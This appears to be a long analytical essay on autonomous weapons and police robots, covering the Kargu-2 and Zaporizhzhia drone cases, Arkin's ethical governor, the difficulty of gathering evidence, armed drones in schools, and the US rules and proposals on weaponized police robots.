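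At about the same time, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) found that Russia and Ukraine were racing to develop AI drones, but neither was using them at scale. On July 3, 2026, three days before the fatal attack in Zaporizhzhia, DSnews published a Ukrainian specialist's warning that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of its Molniya drone there in large numbers.

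#### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first famous claim about an attack without a radio link concerned a 2020 offensive in Libya by forces allied with the government in Tripoli. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), these forces "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating soldiers with remotely piloted aircraft or with autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, a small exploding quadcopter. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

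The Panel did not establish that a robot had killed people on its own, although many newspapers took its report to mean that this had happened for the first time. It wrote "or", so readers cannot tell which weapon hit which target. A drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one at the time. The Panel's phrase "significant casualties", which an article in The Verge applied to the soldiers, refers to air-defence systems that the drones had helped to defeat. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the Panel does not say for certain that these weapons killed anyone.

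The manufacturer's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously. According to the EurAsian Times, he said that an operator presses a button and can cancel until the attack, and that the drone uses autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* reports that Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order. Both men had an interest in selling Turkish drones. Demir was also describing Turkish procedure, but Libyan forces with Turkish advisers carried out the offensive that the Panel described.

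The drones' level of autonomy in Libya is therefore unknown. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* suggests that the drones could probably pick out moving objects but lacked more advanced abilities, and that programming them was itself a form of human control. The attackers presumably knew that enemy convoys were retreating through the area. The Panel's passage mentions no civilian victims, so the case is much better evidence of what armies may be willing to use than of harm to civilians.

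#### Zaporizhzhia

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better. If the Ukrainian findings are right, the operators chose the gas station, let the software choose the exact target and could not intervene after launch. The drone hit a wall on the way, and nothing suggests that its software misidentified the three victims.

Whether autonomy caused their deaths depends on what the strike is compared with. With better navigation, the drone would have hit a propane tank at a gas station, where there are customers all day. A skilled pilot might also have cleared the building and hit the tank. Either strike could have killed other people, perhaps more of them. Choosing a target away from civilians would have protected everyone at the station.

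The decision to attack the gas station put civilians in danger, and the faulty software probably affected who died. Autonomy may also have made the attack possible, if jamming would have stopped a remotely piloted drone. A radio link would have helped the victims only if the operator had wanted to spare them.

### The case that machines would spare civilians

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about a friend's death. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots should be judged against actual soldiers and could behave better than they do. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

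Arkin argues that a robot would have advantages over human soldiers. It has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is sure, even if the enemy shoots first. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It does not get angry. The crew of the *Vincennes* ignored evidence that contradicted their expectations, and a robot need not do the same. It could also record abuses by the soldiers around it, who often protect one another from blame.

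Robots could reduce the risk to civilians at military checkpoints. When a car approaches at night without slowing down, soldiers have a few seconds to decide whether it contains a bomb, and they could die if they wrongly hold fire. Troops in this situation have shot whole families. A robot could let the car reach the barrier, because if the car did contain a bomb, the army would lose a machine rather than soldiers.

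To make a robot follow the law, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks the robot's decision to fire before the weapon can be used. The governor blocks the attack unless the robot's orders require it and no rule forbids it. If both conditions are met, the governor estimates the harm to people nearby and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce that harm. If the expected harm is still too high, the robot does not fire.

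The UN investigator Christof Heyns discussed this proposal in a 2013 report, excerpted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He noted that soldiers' conduct "is not always a very high standard", and that if robots could obey the law better than people, armies might have a duty to use them. Arkin did not think the technology was ready. He supported a moratorium until robots could meet that standard, and expected them to do so first in narrow missions.

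The United States made a more practical version of the argument in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks. The paper listed five kinds of benefit: munitions that disarm or destroy themselves, software that helps commanders notice civilians, better forecasts of a weapon's effects, automated targeting that strikes military objectives more accurately, and robots that reduce the need for soldiers to fire at once in self-defence. Most of these technologies already exist in some form, so the American argument depends less on future progress than Arkin's does.

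However, only automated targeting clearly requires a weapon that selects its own targets. A country could ban such weapons and still have mines that switch themselves off and software that warns of civilians nearby. The benefit at the checkpoint doesn't require autonomy either, because the operator of a remote-controlled robot is out of danger and could wait just as long.

That reply has a limit, since an operator in an office can still be tired or cruel. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region, killing almost 150. The operators were in little danger and could see their victims on video. These attacks are probably the best evidence for Arkin's view, since a machine that really did refuse to attack civilians would have saved those people.

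But autonomy protects civilians from bad operators only if the operators' commanders want to protect civilians. The same army would have had to install the governor and leave it switched on. The commanders who allowed those attacks could have put "person on a bicycle" in a target profile instead. A machine cannot feel hatred, but it also cannot be appalled by an order and refuse it, as soldiers occasionally do.

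Armies also have an economic reason not to make cheap drones wait for certainty. Arkin's robot can hold fire and go back to base, but a small attack drone without an antenna usually can't. An army that requires a certain match before such drones attack will lose many of them without hitting anything. Developers will therefore be under pressure to accept weaker matches as the battery runs down.

"More precise" can mean that a weapon lands closer to the chosen point or that it chooses the right point. Software clearly helps weapons land closer, which can save lives by allowing a smaller warhead. In Asia Times, Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue that technical accuracy is different from lawfulness, because weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires judgement about the particular situation. They add that data from armed conflicts are scarce and almost always insufficient for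 such varied conditions. The governor has the same weakness, because a rule against attacking ambulances works only when the robot recognises the ambulance.

### What a fair comparison would need

Arkin's claim is empirical, so researchers could in principle test it. They would have to give soldiers and machines the same missions, information and rules of engagement, in similar places. Otherwise, a machine that has only ever attacked ships at sea would seem more humane than infantry in a city because there are fewer civilians at sea.

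Researchers comparing soldiers with autonomous weapons would also have to count encounters with civilians, not just attacks. Suppose a patrol meets 1,000 civilians and shoots two, while a machine meets 50 and shoots one. The machine has shot fewer civilians but is ten times as likely to shoot a civilian it meets. The researchers should also record how often each fails to attack a military target, since a weapon that never fires would harm no civilians.

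Wrongful attacks are fairly rare, so a study comparing soldiers with machines needs large samples. If soldiers wrongly attack in one encounter out of 200 and machines in one out of 400, the study would need about 9,400 encounters per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It should count deliberate killings separately, because they depend heavily on the unit and its commanders, and an average could hide those differences.

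Researchers could stage some of these encounters with actors and harmless weapons. But soldiers in an exercise know that nobody will kill them, so they would probably behave better than in war. The staged village would also lack many of the things that confuse a classifier. The measured error rates for both the soldiers and the classifier would therefore be too low, by unknown amounts.

It may also be better to compare the autonomous weapon with a human operator who has the same sensors and software than with a soldier who lacks them. The operator would approve each attack with better information than the soldier has. To justify removing the operator, the weapon would have to do better than the operator using this equipment, at least where a radio link is available.

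A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. If a machine makes half as many wrongful attacks per mission but is so cheap that the army flies three times as many missions, total wrongful attacks rise by 50%. No army has published a comparison that accounts for these problems, so nobody can currently say whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

### Why the evidence is so poor

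The damage from an explosion doesn't show whether a person or software chose the target. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare analyst quoted in Rešlová's collection, makes this point about the Kargu-2 drone: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

A weapon's electronic parts help only a little in determining whether it picked its own target. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer in the Russian drones was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile. A weapon with this module could run image-recognition software, but the software might only help it navigate or follow a target that a person had picked.

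The code is more informative, but investigators can usually read it only if the drone fails to explode. Meduza reports that some of the drones launched at Zaporizhzhia stayed largely intact. The one that killed three people exploded, so much of what outsiders know about it comes from the others. This problem will recur, because drones that kill people usually destroy their own computers. Russia could also encrypt the code in the next version.

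The armies that launch these weapons have better records but seldom publish them. A drone without an antenna can't send back a log of its flight, but its operators still know what target profile and area they gave it. Software that recommends targets can record every score it assigns and every approval. The public knows about Lavender, one such program, mainly because officers talked to a journalist.

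Nearly everyone who comments on a weapon's autonomy has a reason to exaggerate or deny it. A manufacturer may advertise autonomy to buyers and deny it after a scandal. A country under attack may gain sympathy by describing the enemy's drones as killer robots. According to UNIDIR, contractors' boasts about AI are often about as credible as a malign actor's denials that its weapons operate without a human in the loop.

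Because evidence is missing, the harm to civilians could be great or very small. Meduza reports that Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, and that no deaths from them are known. The drones may have killed nobody, or people on the ground may have been unable to tell what hit them. The successes that Arkin predicts would be even harder to find than the failures, because there is nothing to report when a weapon recognises a child and holds fire.

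Armies could preserve evidence without revealing their plans. Before each launch, an army would record the target profile, search area and time limit, and give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the mission, but investigators who later obtain the record can use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has changed it. This would work even for a drone with no antenna, because people choose these settings before it takes off.

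## Police robots and the public

There is no public record of a police force using a robot that decides by itself to use force against a person. But officers have used remote-controlled robots to disarm, gas, pin down and kill people. Some police robots now patrol and watch the public without anyone steering them.

### What police robots do now

The New York Police Department has three kinds of ground robot for places that may be dangerous to enter, such as a flat where an armed man has barricaded himself. Its February 4 policy, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), covers a four-legged robot called Digidog and two tracked robots, PackBot and Avatar. Digidog weighs about 70 pounds and walks at up to 3.5 miles an hour. All three carry cameras and two-way audio, so officers can talk to someone inside without going in. A trained operator must stay at the scene and control the robot manually the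 whole time.

Drones travel farther and have spread faster. In a "drone as first responder" programme, police send a drone to an emergency call, often before any officer arrives. Chula Vista in California began doing this in 2018, with drones launched from the roof of its police headquarters. Isaacs and colleagues cite the department's own figures for average response times to life-threatening calls, which were 3.9 minutes for drones and 6.3 minutes for officers on the ground. These responses aren't equivalent, because a drone can't give first aid when it arrives. In nearly a quarter of cases, the drone's operator could close the call without sending anyone.

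San Francisco's police flew drones about 350 times in 2024 and more than 3,500 times in the first five months of 2026, according to *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The monthly average rose from about 29 flights to more than 700. Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026) reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies across the United States had completed a step required for drone-as-first-responder programmes.

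Patrol robots nominally have the most autonomy in movement. New York put a 400-pound Knightscope robot in the Times Square subway station for about half of 2023. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that people rarely saw it leave its charging pad or go anywhere without a human companion, and the city did not bring it back after the trial. Knightscope claims much better results in Huntington Park, California, including a 46% fall in crime reports. But the police chief there admitted that he had few examples of arrests resulting from the robot, and Isaacs and colleagues advise treating the figures with considerable suspicion.

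Other robots have autonomy in surveillance. Isaacs and colleagues mention Chinese patrol robots that compare faces with a database of suspects, a Chinese road robot that identifies traffic offenders, and robots in Singapore that look for people smoking in prohibited areas. These robots don't decide to use force, but their reports can lead to it. If a robot misreads a number plate and reports a stolen car, armed officers may stop the wrong driver. The officers decide what to do based on the robot's report, and they are as prone to automation bias as anyone else.

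### Force by remote control

In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas shot dead five police officers and then held out in a building. After negotiations broke down, police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated them, killing him. A grand jury later found the killing justified. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, writes that American police have not used a robot for lethal force since.

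The Dallas robot had almost no autonomy and had not been bought as a weapon. Officers turned it into one during the standoff. In the same year, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot with a claw to take a gun from a man. Both robots were remote-controlled and similar, but one suspect died and the other was disarmed because of how officers chose to use them.

San Francisco police received approval to use lethal robots, as Har and Lauer (2022) reported for the Associated Press in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*. The department had 12 working robots at the time and had never attacked anyone with them, according to AlterNet's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill criminal suspects* (2022). A spokesman said there was no specific plan for lethal robots and that their use would be "rare and exceptional". After a public outcry, the city's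 supervisors reversed the decision in December 2022 and banned deadly force by robot. Police in Oakland dropped a similar proposal that autumn.

Axon, which makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it would develop a Taser-equipped drone to stop mass shootings. Many members of its ethics board resigned, worried that the drones would shock innocent students or that hackers would take them over, and Axon halted the project. Isaacs and colleagues say the company has made clear that it has not abandoned the idea. Axon has since bought a firm whose drone attachment fires a salvo of five 165-decibel blasts. Each blast has roughly 18 times the sound pressure of a handgun shot, which measures about 140 decibels.

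In 2024 the California legislature passed AB 2681 without a "no" vote. The bill would have made it an offence to make, sell or operate a robot fitted with a weapon, with fines of $100 to $2,000 (CalMatters, *AB 2681*). It contained no exception for the police, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He supported the bill's aim but objected that police sometimes use remote-controlled robots to deliver "less-lethal force" against armed people who have barricaded themselves in (California Governor's Office, *AB 2681 Veto Message*, 2024). The civil liberties group ACLU California Action (2024) replied that "remote-controlled killing machines" were unnecessary and dangerous.

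The two sides were mostly talking about different weapons. Newsom had something like tear gas in mind, and a bill against lethal weapons alone would have met his stated objection. But the line between lethal and "less lethal" weapons is unclear. A 2014 United Nations report quoted by Common Dreams (2014) warned that rubber bullets, tear gas and water cannon have killed people, and that officials may rely on the label instead of assessing whether the force is excessive. The same amount of gas is more dangerous in a small bedroom with an asthmatic man inside than in a large hall.

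### Armed drones in schools

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, sells schools a system similar to the one Axon halted, but its drones carry pepper gel instead of a Taser. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students, was the first to install the system, called Campus Guardian Angel, and that remote pilots could fly drones there by October 2026. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reported that at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to get the drones.

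DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) describes drones stored in boxes in school corridors. When a teacher presses a panic button or an AI camera detects a weapon, professional pilots in Austin take control, using the drones' cameras and a detailed map of the building and aiming to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. The company's head, Justin Marston, told Central Florida Public Media (*Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*, 2025) that a drone first sounds a siren and orders the attacker to drop the gun and lie down, then uses pepper spray. The drone can also ram a person at 60 miles an hour.

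Software may therefore start the response, but a person chooses whom to spray. So far no school has used the drones in a shooting. Blad (2026) reports in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that they cannot fly through closed doors and that several teachers may press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to tell where the attacker is. In June 2026, EFF said that the demonstrations it had seen used stationary mannequins, and that a gunman shooting at a small moving drone could hit students fleeing behind it. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, worries that pilots might attack a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman.

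Lavarello's worry is more serious because real attacks are rare. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 up to late May, a rate of perhaps 30 a year. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so an average school would have one such shooting about every 3,000 years. Even one false alarm per school every ten years would mean about 300 false alarms for each real shooting. In nearly all of them, the pilots would find nobody with a gun and should do nothing. But sometimes they would find a school police officer with a gun drawn, looking for the reported attacker.

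Because school shootings are so rare, Florida's pilot programme is also a poor test of the drones. The state plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. The three schools will almost certainly go through the year without a shooting, even if the drones could not have stopped one.

### One person at one moment

Christof Heyns, the United Nations investigator who reported on military robots in 2013, turned to policing a year later. Presenting his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he said that an armed drone under remote control "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do". According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he meant duties such as using the minimum force the circumstances require and helping people who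 need help. He thought that weapons whose computers decide on the use of force would make the problem worse.

His argument starts from the difference between a state's relationship with the people it protects and its relationship with its enemies in war. Police must respond to one person's conduct, a rule that Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls a duty to individuate the use of force. A machine's test record, however, describes how it performs across many people.

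Suppose a robot with a Taser shocks anyone its software labels "about to attack", and 98% of these labels are right. A police chief can forecast fairly well that about 20 of every 1,000 shocks will hit people who were no threat. The robot is predictable in the sense that matters to a manufacturer or an insurer. But one of those 20 people may be a man reaching for his inhaler, and the 98% accuracy rate is not a reason for shocking him.

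Police may not harm a few innocent suspects to get good results on average, whereas an attacker in war may accept some civilian deaths under the proportionality rule. The law may excuse an officer who makes an honest mistake about the man with the inhaler, but the officer has to justify the mistake by what the man did and how it looked at the time.

One could object that officers also judge people by averages. An officer who shoots because a suspect reached for his waistband is relying on a generalisation about people who do that. If officers facing the same 1,000 people would have wrongly used force against 50 of them, insisting on human judgement would mean that 30 more people suffer a painful shock or worse. The machine's record is therefore relevant to whether police should use it.

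Someone who agrees with Heyns can reply that a good officer tests the generalisation before acting on it. The officer can shout "Show me your hands", step behind a car, or listen when the man's sister says he has asthma. This is a strong argument against a robot that matches people to a fixed profile, but a weaker one against a future robot that can talk, wait and change its assessment. If such a robot did all this better than officers do, the case against it would have to rest on something other than predictability, such as the view that a person should take responsibility for using force on another person. Heyns also held that view, and asked who would be responsible if things went wrong once officers were less personally involved.

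### Time and distance

Remote control is a good answer to part of Heyns's criticism, because it can give officers longer to judge the person they are facing. A man with a knife five metres away could reach an officer in about a second. If the officer stays behind a wall and sends in a robot, nobody has to act until the man threatens himself or somebody else. Isaacs and colleagues list several ways this could reduce shootings. Officers who are less frightened may judge better, negotiators have time to arrive, and a robot can get close enough to use a Taser where an officer would have to use a gun.

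Some cases are encouraging. In Chula Vista, somebody reported a man waving a gun, and a drone arrived before the officers did. Its operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter, and the officers learned on their way that the man was unarmed. The Sacramento deputies with the magnet also kept their distance. However, police departments are much more likely to publicise cases like these than ones where a drone frightened somebody or the video froze. To show that robots reduce shootings overall, researchers would have to compare similar calls with and without them.

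Neither of those drones carried a weapon in the ordinary sense. One supplied information and the other a magnet, so the argument from time and distance supports having robots more than it supports arming them.

Newsom's case is harder. When a man with a rifle has locked himself in a hotel room, the alternative to a robot with tear gas may be officers breaking down the door, and the robot is probably safer for everyone. Opponents reply that police will use force more often, or sooner, once it carries no risk for them. Both views could be right in different incidents. In a single standoff, a robot could allow police to wait six hours or to send in gas after twenty minutes.

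The argument that remote control gives police more time to decide largely fails in a school shooting. The officers or pilots may be perfectly safe, but waiting could get students killed, which is why Mithril advertises a 15-second response. Its pilots therefore get the distance of remote control without much of the extra time that would help them avoid a mistake.

### Seeing through a robot

A remote operator may have more time to decide but usually has less information. According to the NYPD policy, unmanned ground vehicles often have restricted camera angles, poor lighting and trouble transmitting video. An officer in the doorway can glance to the side and see a child behind the sofa, while an operator has to turn the camera and may not know there is a reason to. A drone overhead can show the whole yard, which an officer at the gate can't see, but faces are hard to read from above.

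Video also arrives late. If, for example, the picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 0.5 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to get back, the robot is acting on a scene that is 0.9 seconds old. This delay hardly matters when the robot is opening a door, but a man can drop a knife in that time, and a blast or a burst of pepper gel will still hit him.

Isaacs and colleagues also worry that officers operating robots will use force more readily when they see a person only on a screen, and quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game. If several people watch the same feed, each may feel less responsible for what happens, but the group might also restrain an officer who is about to overreact. Isaacs and colleagues say the question needs more study. One pilot's remark about war is weak evidence of how a sheriff's deputy would behave,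 especially when the deputy may have to explain an injury to a judge.

A robot's "remote" operator may be nearby or far away. The deputies in Sacramento were at the garage. New York's operators have to be at the scene, so they can hear shouting and talk to the neighbours, and an officer beside them can go in to give first aid. Mithril's pilots sit about 1,000 miles from Deltona. If one of them sprays the wrong student, the pilot can't rinse her eyes or explain to her what happened, so Heyns's point about helping people in need applies fully.

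New York's police department does not record or keep any video or sound from its ground robots, so investigators could not see what the operator saw during an incident. This protects the privacy of people whose homes the robots enter. Officers must log the date, time, place, purpose, operator and the person who authorised the robot, but the log won't show whether a man was raising his hands or a weapon. A reasonable compromise would be to record video and sound but delete them quickly unless the robot had touched somebody or somebody had been hurt.

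### Who bears the errors

Police robots can harm some groups more than others even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose a patrol robot wrongly matches one innocent face in 1,000 with a wanted person. If police send enough robots to scan 10,000 faces a day in one neighbourhood and 1,000 in another, the first gets ten false matches a day and the second gets one. If the software also errs twice as often on residents of the first neighbourhood, the ratio rises to 20 to one. An engineer could remove the difference in error rates by improving the software, but the difference in the number of faces scanned depends on where police send the robots.

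Isaacs and colleagues note that police have used other surveillance technology disproportionately in poorer communities and communities of color, and some experts expect the same with robots. The bias can also perpetuate itself. If two districts have equal numbers of traffic offences, but a department starts with three robots in one and one robot in the other, the robots will record about three times as many offences in the first district. Software that uses those records to predict where offences happen will recommend sending most of the robots back there, and each month's data will seem to confirm its predictions.

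A robot could leave less room for prejudice than an officer does. Isaacs and colleagues imagine one that enforces a traffic rule against everybody who breaks it or against nobody. That would be fairer within a given street, but it wouldn't prevent prejudice in choosing which streets get a robot. People also may not want perfect enforcement of some laws, such as the one against jaywalking, which legislators passed assuming that police would rarely enforce it.

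The NYPD says it does not believe its ground robots have a disparate impact on any protected group, citing safeguards such as using the robots only in emergencies and never for patrol. These safeguards reduce the risk of disparate impact, but emergencies aren't spread evenly over a city, and neither are officers' decisions about what counts as one. Officers already log every place where they use a robot, so the department could publish the totals by neighbourhood for others to check. The Policing Project would go further with patrol robots and have police announce where they plan to send them and why.

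### Which rules apply

Matthew Guariglia of EFF told Governing that most American police departments have no rules on how officers may use robots. Existing rules and proposals differ mainly in which machines and people they cover.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Covers drones? | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York police policy, February 2026 | In force; the department can change it | No | Weapons, patrol, crowd control and immobilising a suspect |
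| New York City Council bill, April 2026 | Introduced | No | Armed robots, and any use likely to injure |
| California's AB 2681, 2024 | Vetoed | Yes | Making, selling or operating a robot fitted with a weapon |
| New York University moratorium | Proposal | Yes | All force against people by police robots, and threats of it |
| Digital rights campaign, June 2026 | Proposal | Yes | All bodily harm by drone or robot, and buying armed ones |

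Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026), which relies on a CBS News report, says that supporters of the council bill want to make the department's ban on arming robots permanent. Two other council members introduced a similar bill in 2021, and Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other cities. As of 2026, the ban was still only police policy.

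Real incidents show gaps in the wording of these bills. In Lubbock, a robot used tear gas and also pinned a man down with its own weight. AB 2681 would probably have covered the tear gas but not the pinning, which required no weapon. The New York council bill closes that gap by forbidding any use likely to cause physical injury, but it leaves out drones, which are spreading fastest and which other companies are already arming. A ban only on buying armed robots would not have covered the Dallas case, where officers improvised the weapon.

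Another reason several of these rules don't cover the school drones is that employees of a private company fly them. The New York policy and the moratorium bind only the police, but AB 2681 applied to anybody who operated an armed robot. EFF's proposal would also cover the school drones, since it asks cities and states not to buy such machines.

The Sacramento magnet helps test whether a ban goes too far. The Policing Project would forbid police robots to touch people without consent, except to protect them in a search and rescue or to keep them away from a hazard, and it would forbid force and physical threats altogether. The drone touched only the knife, so its use was probably acceptable under these rules, although a man with a drone a few inches from his hand could well feel threatened. Regulators who want to permit such uses should say so explicitly, because a cautious department might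 otherwise send in officers with guns instead of the drone.

The Policing Project gives two reasons for a moratorium. The first is that police oversight is too weak, and officers are too well shielded from liability, for robotic force to be reasonably safe at present. The second is that there is too little research on its effects. It suggests that a task force could study the subject during the moratorium. This may not settle the matter, because researchers can't measure how armed robots affect real standoffs while their use is banned. They could still learn a lot from exercises with actors and from the unarmed robots that police already have.

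EFF worries that companies will settle the question before legislators do. It points to Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, which supplies drones to many police departments. Bry said in 2026 that it had been a mistake to suggest Skydio would stop the military from arming its products. His remark shows that a manufacturer's restrictions can disappear when its chief executive changes his mind, but it isn't evidence of a plan to arm police drones, because he was answering a question about the military.

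State legislators have mostly dealt with surveillance. Ohio's 2026 law requires police to get a warrant for a drone search wherever they would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026). A Massachusetts bill backed by the ACLU of Massachusetts and the robot maker Boston Dynamics would have required a warrant for robots to enter private property and banned arming them, but it did not pass. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill aimed at civilians and a Montana proposal that would also have applied to local police.

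Guariglia (2026) linked armed police robots to the Geneva talks in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published nine days after the Review Conference ended. He wrote that Americans have no laws protecting them from police who use armed drones and robots. This is true of most of the country, but San Francisco bans deadly force by robot.

The Geneva talks will not fill the gap because they concern weapons in armed conflict. Human rights law governs ordinary policing and, according to a 2025 report summarised in Creamer Media's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), applies in both peace and war. But it has no specific rule on autonomous weapons. If a government bought drones that select and attack people by themselves, a new Geneva protocol might forbid its army to use them in war but leave its police free to fly them over a demonstration, unless domestic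 law or a human rights court stopped them.
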